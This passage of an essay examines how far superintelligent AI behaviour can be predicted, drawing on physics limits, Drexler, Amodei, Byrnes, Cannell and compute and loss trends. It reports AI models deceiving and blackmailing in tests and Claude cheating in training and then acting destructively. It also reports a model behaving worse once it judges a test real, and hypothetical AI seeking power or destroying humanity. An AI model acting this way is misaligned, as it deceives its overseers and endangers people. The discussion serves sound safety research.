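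Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that acts has no such protection. They constructed languages that give a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows an arbitrary rule and gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects a reasonably high reward for doing so. Since it never breaks the rule, it never gets evidence that the loss of reward isn't real. In a game that rewards correct guesses of 0 or 1, such an agent may be right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a suitable choice of language, AIXI can score close to the minimum and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

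One reply is that these languages are contrived. But Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural choice of language and failed, and a rule that admits only languages with short interpreters still requires someone to choose the language the interpreters are written in. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. That removes the dependence on language in the long run, but the agent must then try actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous. So the upper limit on prediction holds up fairly well, but the ranking of agents depends on a choice of language that nobody knows how to justify.

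Genewein and colleagues also concede that the theory has not produced practical algorithms that scale, and that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine. But they think it may help explain why current methods work. Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next piece of text and giving it a penalty of −log2 p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is one bit if p is 1/2 and ten bits if p is 1/1,024. The total penalty is roughly the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, so better prediction means better compression. The extreme case is the shortest program that prints the text, and K is the length of that program. On this view, pretraining is a limited approximation of universal prediction, and developers could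 add planning to make a general agent.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a 2026 paper, takes the opposing view, based on the difference between statistical patterns in data and the programs that generate the data. For example, the digits of pi look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit appears, yet a short program can generate them. Genewein and colleagues call their own argument neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning. Their argument also applies only to systems that learn by prediction.

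### Energy and the speed of light

Physics supplies limits that don't depend on a choice of language. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). A machine running on 20 watts at 300 K could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

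The limit holds whatever algorithms the machine uses, but *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) puts the waste heat of real computers at orders of magnitude above the minimum. The ceiling also rises with the power supply, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase fifty million times as many bits as a 20-watt machine. In principle, a computer could avoid some of this energy use through reversible operations, which discard no information. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) therefore bases its minimum energies for intelligent systems on irreversible operations.

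Brains obey the same physics and manage human thought on 20 watts, so the limit allows at least that level of ability for that much power. It doesn't suggest that machines must stop near human ability. How much more thinking the same energy could support depends on how well a machine's algorithms use each erasure.

The speed of light sets a clearer limit on very fast machines. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, like Vinge's imagined prisoner, this would feel like more than eighteen hours. A machine spread across the planet could not think at that speed as a single unit, and would have to work more like an organisation whose offices communicate by letter.

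### What a feat requires

Genewein and colleagues concede that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a specific feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. A limit on resources rules out a feat only if the feat is known to need more than the limit allows. An engineer who knows how deep a mine is and how much water must be pumped out can use Carnot's formula to calculate the least heat required. But nobody knows how much computing it would take to find a cure for ageing, or whether a full cure exists.

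Theory can rule out some brute-force methods. A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. If a computer at 300 K erased just one bit for each key, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, which is the Sun's entire output for more than 10^22 years. Greater intelligence would not make that method work on such a computer. But a flaw in the cipher might make it unnecessary to try every key, and the energy calculation can't rule out such a flaw. Worst-case hardness, meaning how fast the work grows with problem size on the most difficult inputs, is also a limited guide, because a good approximate answer is often enough. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that negative results from theory may be "somewhat vacuous in practice".

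### Chaos, missing data and slow experiments

Limits on what a machine can know are more useful for ruling out particular feats. In a chaotic system such as the weather, the range of a detailed forecast is

range = doubling time × log2(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, extending the forecast by a year requires measurements 2^182 times as accurate, a factor of more than 10^54, which no instrument could achieve. The formula contains no term for intelligence, so a cleverer forecaster with the same instruments faces the same limit. Legg and Hutter point out that chaotic systems are computable. The obstacle is therefore measurement, and unlimited computing power would not remove it. This obstacle limits forecasting more than control, as the thermostat example shows.

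Missing data can limit prediction even when nothing is chaotic. Dominitz and Manski give the example of an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If none of the others supported him, his true support was 0.7%, and if all of them did, it was 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. No analyst, however intelligent, could narrow it without an assumption about the people who didn't respond or a different kind of data about them. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current AI is on course to choose such assumptions better than people do, but this doubt applies to one kind of design, whereas the range follows from arithmetic. A superintelligence with access to other records might do much better than the pollsters.

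Experiments limit how fast a superintelligence could do research. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions and building things take time, and that nobody can simulate organisms or economies precisely enough to replace every test. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results. Even if a machine did the thinking instantly, the project would take two years, so it could go at most five times faster. Yet Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to do ten years of expert work in one year or less. To meet that standard on this project, a machine would also have to shorten the wait for results.

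Some of the waiting may be avoidable. A machine with better hypotheses would need fewer experiments, and it could run many of them at once or replace some with simulations. Treatments for ageing are harder to speed up, because testing directly whether they make people live longer takes decades. Researchers could look for early signs in blood or tissue instead, but they would first have to establish that those signs predict how long people live.

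## The case that predictions need the design

Limits from mathematics and physics apply to every machine, so they don't help in choosing between two equally capable ones. Critics of design-independent arguments think that most of what people want to know about a superintelligence depends on how equally capable machines differ.

The physicist Richard Feynman used to tell how he learned to count off a minute in his head and found that he could read while he counted but could not talk. His friend John Tukey, a mathematician, could talk but not read. Feynman was silently saying the numbers, while Tukey was picturing a tape with numbers passing by. A test of counting alone would have shown no difference between them. An observer had to know how each man counted to predict which distraction would spoil his count.

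Knowing that a machine is competent can still leave much of its behavior unpredictable. Suppose a machine will face thirty situations and has two possible responses to each. It could behave in 2^30 ways, or about a billion. If competence requires one particular response in twenty-five of the situations, 2^5, or 32, equally competent ways remain. We can rule out nearly all the possibilities if we know the machine is competent, but we still can't predict its responses in the other five situations, which might include ones where nobody is checking its work. The number of situations left open depends on the activity. A chess player strong enough to beat everyone has few free choices because most moves affect the result, while an assistant that answers letters competently may have many.

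### The unspecified designer

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, published an early version of the objection in August 2009. The essay was probably written by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall and is titled *The Black Box Fallacy*, after the term for a device described only by its inputs and outputs. *The Black Box Fallacy* starts from Feynman's story and argues that every way of thinking makes some insights easier to reach and others harder, so "a superintelligence" is not a definite idea until its way of thinking is specified.

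The author compares such talk with Intelligent Design, the theory that an unnamed designer made living things. The author thinks the theory fails because it explains nothing, whatever its religious origins. Evolution explains the odd features of animals, but a designer would explain them only if people knew how the designer's mind worked. Ranking cockroaches, humans and superintelligence along a line has the same defect, and resembles the medieval Great Chain of Being, which ranked beasts, men, angels and God. Weird Things' blog post *why you just can't black box an a.i.* (2012) says more bluntly that enthusiasts describe AI as a black box because they don't know how anyone would build it.

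The comparison is fair to some predictions but not others. Just as an unspecified designer is compatible with any animal, a superintelligence with an unspecified goal is compatible with almost any future. But most people who play against Stockfish don't know how it works, and they can still predict that they will lose.

The Foresight essay also forecasts that machine intelligence will not go far above the human level. Given enough material for two brains, evolution usually produces two small ones instead of one large one. The essay guesses that artificial minds will follow a similar pattern, Zipf's law, in which a mind ten times as large is about a tenth as common. Groups of human-level minds with different specialities would then do about as well as any single greater mind. Tim Tyler, a reader, replied that sperm whales have very large brains, that Google's data centres were already enormous,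 and that a pattern in animal brains was hardly a compelling case for a low ceiling. The forecast is also awkward for an essay about black boxes, because it relies on a generalisation about brains and economics and uses no fact about how any AI works.

### By what steps?

Alexander Kruel, an early critic of these arguments on the web forum LessWrong, asked how a superintelligence would make its discoveries. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he complained that people treat intelligence as a cornucopia of new ideas and assume that a more intelligent machine will be closer to its next discovery. Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight. If each improvement doubles the reach of the light, but the next important discovery is three times as far away as the last, the improved machine is in a worse position than its predecessor.

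He also argued that people reach truly new ideas partly by luck and partly through slow contact with the world. He imagined a copy of a toddler's mind running inside a computer and asked what stops it from quickly becoming a master of manipulation. One answer is that the copy has not had years of reactions from other people, which faster thinking would not supply.

One reader replied that human intelligence seems to have brought accelerating returns so far. Another argued that a machine could be dangerous without improving itself, because so many fast processors already exist for it to run on. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to study whether discoveries get harder faster than machines get better.

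Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero did so by playing against itself. The steps Kruel wanted to know turned out to be those of a particular design, in which a neural network suggested moves and judged positions, a search used the network to look ahead, and the results of the games trained the network further. Yet anyone who had predicted that a machine would manage it, without knowing how, would have been right. Feedback in chess is also instant, faultless and easy to produce, so Kruel's argument is stronger for subjects in which feedback comes slowly.

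### One agent or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether a superintelligence would be an agent at all. He observes that earlier studies usually modelled AI as a mind that chooses whatever best serves one set of preferences. Theorists first developed this model as an idealisation of human decision makers, and Drexler thinks it includes assumptions drawn from biology. An animal has to feed itself, escape danger and reproduce with a single brain, but engineers can build a separate system for each job.

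His alternative is a collection of AI services, each performing some task. Translation is his example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow until it covers nearly every task people want done. No single service needs to be able to do everything or to have aims beyond its own task.

Suppose a company wants a new aircraft. A single superintelligent agent would take over the project, choose its own methods and carry on until the aircraft flew. In Drexler's arrangement, one service would propose designs, another would test them in simulation and a third would estimate costs and risks, and people would choose among the results. The two arrangements might produce identical aircraft, but they lead to different predictions about nearly everything else.

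| Question | One goal-directed agent | Drexler's services |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI improve AI? | The agent rewrites itself | AI tools speed up research across many separate systems |
| Where do new abilities come from? | The agent acquires them | Development services build another service |
| What does the system aim at? | One set of preferences about the world | A limited task for each service |
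| Does it seek resources and survival? | Yes, for a wide range of goals | Not in general, since a limited task need not call for them |
| Can AI keep AI in check? | Not if there is only one agent | Yes, because services can compete and criticise one another |
| When do powerful agents appear? | On the way to superintelligence | Probably after services have already reached that level |
| What is the main danger? | The agent works against people | People misuse services, or services disrupt society |

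None of this requires knowing the algorithms. Drexler advises people to pay attention to services rather than to how developers implement them. He relies on knowledge of how developers produce AI systems and divide up the work. The same neural network could serve as a component in either column of the table, so someone who understood the network perfectly could still make the wrong forecast by misjudging what people would build around it.

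Drexler presents the services model partly as a description of AI development and partly as advice. Developers may not take the advice, so the model is less secure as a prediction. He also concedes that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers still need to work out what would keep a collection of services from behaving like one. By 2026 the industry had moved some way towards agents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the "powerful AI" he expects as one model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and completes assignments lasting days or weeks without help. Such a model is far more general than a translation service. But developers could run millions of copies and give each a limited job, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

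### What an AI developer has seen

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the best-known recent case against predicting AI behaviour from general principles. He rejects both the forecast that AI cannot become dangerous because developers train it to do what people ask, and the opposite forecast that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power. He answers the first by saying that models have already shown deception, blackmail and much else in tests.

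He argues for that second forecast as follows. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with almost all of them. The model therefore generalises, and acquires either a desire for power or a habit of reasoning that leads it to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there, at the expense of humans.

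Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people have mistaken for proof. He thinks the weak step is the claim that the model generalises the lesson. What a network learns from millions of training environments has repeatedly surprised its developers, and he thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong. Attempts to replace the story with mathematics also have critics, including David Thorstad, who raises five challenges in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

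Amodei thinks the argument also assumes, without saying so, that a model will have one narrow goal and will pursue it by calculating consequences. He doubts this because developers pretrain language models on human writing. Predicting the next line of a novel requires predicting what a character would say, so the model picks up a vast range of humanlike motivations, which Amodei calls personas. Further training then seems mostly to select one or more of these personas. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its own methods and discover that power would be useful.

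Amodei supports this with an experiment on Claude, Anthropic's model. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too. He thinks cheating against instructions had pushed the model towards the persona of a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by instead asking Claude to cheat at every opportunity, because this would help them understand the training environments.

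Someone who knew only how capable Claude was and what the training rewarded would have had no reason to expect this cure to work. It left the opportunities to cheat unchanged but altered what cheating implied about the character the model was playing, and only a theory of how the model works makes that seem relevant. The experiment is good evidence that knowing the design can improve a prediction, but weaker evidence that the persona theory is right in general. The broadest form of the theory is that Claude's basic mechanisms began as ways of simulating characters, which Amodei describes as a hypothesis his researchers are still looking for ways to test.

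Design knowledge may also help where tests fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal state of a test model so that it would treat a situation as real, it behaved worse. A safe model and one that behaves well only because it has detected the test can give identical answers, just as Feynman and Tukey could count equally well using different methods. Amodei's remedy is interpretability, the study of what a network computes and why. He compares it to opening a watch that is keeping good time and finding a worn part that will soon break. In principle, researchers who understood a model's mechanism could predict its behaviour in situations they can't stage.

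AI developers so far understand only parts of how their models work. Amodei says that developers grow AI models more than they build them. Anthropic has identified tens of millions of features in Claude's network that match ideas people recognise, and has traced some of the circuits that combine them, including the steps that lead from "the state containing Dallas" to its capital. In Marr's terms, developers know the hardware completely but have to reconstruct the algorithm afterwards, much as neuroscientists do with animals. If predicting AI requires knowing its design, even the companies that make it lack much of the knowledge they need.

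### The worry that Amodei accepts

Amodei still accepts what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic argument. In this version, models develop many strange behaviours for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, a behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive could threaten humanity. The argument doesn't depend on knowing in advance how that behaviour will arise.

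His examples have little to do with seeking power as a means to an end. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, and do the same. It might take a moral argument to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals. It might treat the world as a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players. Even a desire for power could simply be part of a model's personality, as it is in some people.

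This version is less detailed, which makes it easier to defend. It relies on four general features (intelligence, independent action, coherence and poor controllability) that many kinds of AI could have, so it resembles the design-independent arguments that Amodei criticises. Its conclusion is weaker, however, because Amodei says only that a disaster is a real possibility and rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

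Kraus suggested that other AI systems might help protect people from a hostile one. Amodei replies that companies use similar training methods, and that most systems may eventually come from a very small number of base models. This knowledge of the industry makes him more worried on this point. Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of turning hostile. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten turn hostile is one in ten billion. If a single flaw in a shared training method determines whether they all turn hostile, the chance is 10%. An observer who knew how many systems there were, but not how companies had trained them, could be wrong by a factor of a billion.

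### Replies to Amodei

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the assumption of a single narrow goal a straw man. His *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that writers imagined a machine that wants only paperclips because that made the mechanics easier to explain. A machine that wanted a hundred things would lead to the same results. For example, suppose a machine values each paperclip at 2 points and each staple at 3, and both need the same amount of wire. It will turn all the wire into staples. If each additional staple is worth less, it will eventually switch to paperclips, but people will still get no wire.

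This answers half of Amodei's charge. The number of goals makes little difference to a machine that ranks every possible action by its consequences and takes the best. But Amodei also doubts that AI models work that way. Two systems that write software on request could produce the same program on ordinary jobs but choose their actions differently. One looks for whatever actions would make the software most likely to get written, and may find that taking over more computers would help. The other applies habits it has acquired that produce good code. It might understand an argument for taking over more computers without being moved to act on it.

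Zvi accepts that psychological complexity describes current models well, but he expects it to disappear. He thinks it is a way of coping with limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will have fewer of them and act more nearly optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. He adds that a machine that followed an ideal of virtue, rather than calculating consequences, might also conclude that it would be good to become more powerful. Amodei's evidence comes from models that still have these limitations, so it doesn't settle whether Zvi is right about the trend.

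Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in remarks quoted by Zvi that AI companies reverse the burden of proof when they ask critics for definitive evidence of disaster. He thinks the companies ought to show that their projects are safe. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a podcast episode with Stewart, Shapira lists the claim of inevitability as another straw man. Stewart's point matters for policy, but it doesn't make either forecast more accurate. Knowing little about a system's design weakens confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of doom.

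Zvi also agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei is shortsighted in considering only modest gains in capability. The objection is serious because Amodei himself thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. If so, models that nobody has studied could soon replace the ones he drew his evidence from.

### An alarming forecast from the brain

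Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, agrees with Amodei that algorithms matter but reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes points out that "AI" covers everything from A*, a standard method of finding the shortest route through a network, to language models. Expecting these two to behave alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

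Byrnes argues that random actions would almost never found a company or invent a new science, so if a machine does these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The machine may imitate skilled humans, or it may have preferences about the future and search for actions that satisfy them, which he calls consequentialism.

Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because most of the people they imitate are not. A consequentialist algorithm instead searches for whatever scores highest. Given the aim of making a person happy, it may find that forcibly drugging the person scores very well. Given a penalty for lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant regularly saw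 this kind of behaviour.

Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot lead to superintelligence. In his thought experiment, millions of AI systems spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a virtual world. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to teach them, but Byrnes thinks today's language models could not do the same. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a process that judged ideas by their consequences could do this for centuries without going wrong. One reader answered that human inventors have social instincts, so a model that imitated how people invent things might also inherit their restraint. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between.

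In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes adds a forecast about speed. The human cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he thinks they run more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Brains of this design evolved for life on the African savannah and later produced farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple, very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers have not found yet.

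Once they do, he expects events to move very fast. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. Getting from the first clearly relevant system to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. The sudden rise he predicts does not depend on recursive self-improvement, which would only make it faster. He thinks such AI is probably five to 25 years away, but has little confidence in that estimate.

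One objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes answered that a million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had long gone unclaimed. He added that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though he considered wheels on suitcases an exception.

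Some parts of this forecast are better supported than others. The brain proves that a physical system can learn as humans do, using 20 watts and a modest genome. The figures of a single graphics chip and thirty person-years are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories about it contradict one another.

### A calmer forecast from the same brain

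Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for renting graphics chips, also reasons from the brain, but he expects gradual progress. In 2023 he argued against a scenario he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than humans quickly makes itself many orders of magnitude better on ordinary hardware. That would require enormous gains from new software on existing chips, enormous gains from chips that existing factories could make, or a completely new way of manufacturing.

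Cannell thinks none of these is readily available. He argues that evolution has brought the brain close to the best possible use of its energy, so a clever redesign would not do vastly more thinking per watt. Chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation. He also expects any system as capable as a human to need training on the scale a brain gets, which a machine could not avoid by rewriting its own code. He considers even hiring or stealing ten times as many chips largely unrealistic at short notice. His view of the brain also led him, he says, to predict that networks trained on human writing would think in humanlike ways, which makes him less worried about alien goals.

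His critics replied that an AI doesn't have to be efficient if it can be big. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million brains, so even if machines only ever matched the brain's efficiency, one centre could support fifty million human-level minds, the same number as in Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses". Another critic remarked that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they are far less efficient than an antimatter bomb would be. Evolution also had no reason to make the brain efficient at tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers.

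Cannell's argument is about how suddenly AI could surpass humans, not whether it can. The replies about size don't refute it, because data centres take years to build. Byrnes challenges it more directly. He thinks the brain's learning algorithm would need very little computing. Both study the brain but disagree about how much computing its abilities require. Until someone understands the brain well enough to settle that, reasoning from its design supports both a sudden rise and a gradual one.

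### A design that may not exist yet

The main objection to relying on design knowledge is that people can only know about designs that exist. If superintelligence comes from an algorithm that nobody has invented, studying today's models may be misleading. Byrnes considers the known relationship between computing and performance irrelevant to the kind of AI he expects, because it describes a different algorithm. The same objection applies to Amodei's personas, to Drexler's account of how companies develop AI, and to any circuit that researchers trace inside Claude.

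One reply is that a new design would be only partly new. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander arranges AI methods in a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer (the network design behind current language models) from 2017, and training chatbots on human feedback from 2022. Even sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong only when it turned to language models. LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks any successor will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one.

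Alexander also estimates how soon a successor might come, using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If a method has been in the lead for a years, the figures he gives fit the formula

chance that it leads for another t years = a/(a + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so by this rule the chance that they last three more years is 9/(9+3), or 75%. That leaves a one in four chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches one in four within about five years. These figures are rough and the rule isn't specific to AI, but they suggest that detailed knowledge of present models could go out of date quickly.

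A fact that depends on an old branch of the family tree should hold for more of the possible successors than a fact that depends on a recent one. For example, developers have trouble reading a network's algorithm from its billions of numerical settings because the network learned those settings from data. Deep learning in general works this way, so the difficulty would probably remain with a successor to the transformer. The personas come from the more recent and specific practice of training a model to predict human writing. There would be no reason to expect them in a machine that learned as Byrnes imagines, without first imitating people.

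## Predicting from measured trends

A trend can outlast the designs that produced it. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, while engineers replaced every kind of chip in use at the start. Someone plotting this trend in 1990 could have made a fair guess at how much computing power a dollar would buy in 2020 without knowing how the chips would be built. Many forecasters therefore trust measured trends in hardware, spending and software more than arguments about intelligence in general or guesses about future designs. Robin Hanson similarly prefers abstractions that have already passed tests on other cases.

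Predicting from a measured trend requires measurements of existing systems, all of them weaker than a superintelligence, and some reason to expect the trend to continue. Cornwall's steam engines show how well this can work and how it can fail. From 1811, mine owners paid for monthly public reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled in about thirty years. Extending the trend in 1825 would have predicted the next fifteen years fairly well, even though physicists still had no sound theory of heat. Then the improvement stopped, and nothing in the earlier figures showed that it would.

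### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method gets the same test score from a third of the computing, a company's existing chips can do what three times as many did before. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute grows by the product:

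1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

They round this down to a factor of 10 per year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10^10, so a company could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy it can run today.

The figure for algorithms is the hardest of the three to measure. One way is to choose a fixed result and track how much computing is needed to reach it. In 2012 a network called AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs, and the computing needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used language models instead. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe to see how much ability rises with computing alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms, which they estimated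 at a sixfold gain a year. But the estimates from three generations of Meta's models differed widely, so the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute in a year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 3.75 | 550,000 |
| 3 (Genewein and colleagues) | 11.25 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 6 (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 22.5 | 3 × 10^13 |
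| 50 (high end, Ho and colleagues) | 187.5 | 5 × 10^22 |

Changing the yearly factor from 3 to 6 multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand, because the doubling compounds every year. Other methods don't narrow the range much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts improvements made after a model's main training, and estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year.

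The spending trend cannot last ten years. At 2.5 times a year, spending on AI computing would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade. If it started at $100 billion a year, it would reach about $950 trillion, roughly eight times what the world economy now produces. Genewein and colleagues also consider the case where spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This is one of the safer forecasts in the subject, because it concerns the price of abilities that machines already have.

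Algorithms may now matter more than computing power. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations by common estimates, and the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would put them at about 10^27 by 2026. That trend may still hold for the largest runs, but it would have been a poor guide to which models were best. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish draws the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps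 the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

### A target taken from biology

A forecaster can use a growth rate to predict a date only if they know how much effective compute is enough. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate that amount in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

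A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so in the 10^9 seconds (about thirty years) a person takes to grow up and learn a profession, it performs about 10^24. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much training a neural network would need if it did as much computing as a brain. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to find when a project could afford that much computation. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

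The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the target changes the predicted date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it crosses the whole range of seventeen powers of ten in seventeen years, and a forecaster who sets the target ten times too high predicts a date one year too late. Cotra assumed slower growth, so her dates were more spread out.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains and forecast human-level machines for about 2010. Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use computing too differently for such comparisons to support a forecast. A brain also runs on 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. An estimate of the computing that today's methods need becomes useless once someone finds a better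 method, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive methods to be new ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that the biological figures are more useful as a rough bound than as a best guess. If known methods would work with enough computing, a better method can only bring the date forward. So Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, and she later moved her own forecast earlier. But the bound holds only if known methods would work with enough computing, and the existence of brains doesn't establish that.

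### From computing power to loss

AI developers have a more direct way to connect computing with results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss changes as developers use more computing. Loss is the average penalty a model receives when it predicts the next piece of text. When nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a simple rule:

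loss = constant × (computing)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it by about 11%. Developers can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. Genewein and colleagues call such scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down.

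No law of this kind gives the loss at which a model will be able to prove a theorem or run a business. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

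Zvi also points out that GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and is far more capable. Loss measures only pretraining, and OpenAI made most of its progress in those years with reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

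The loss then began to fall about seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. If the acceleration is real, a forecast that extended the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within months.

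### Many tests on one scale

Test scores measure ability more directly than loss does, but any one test is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later strong models all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues deal with this by benchmark stitching, which puts many tests, or benchmarks, on one scale. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assume that

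score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

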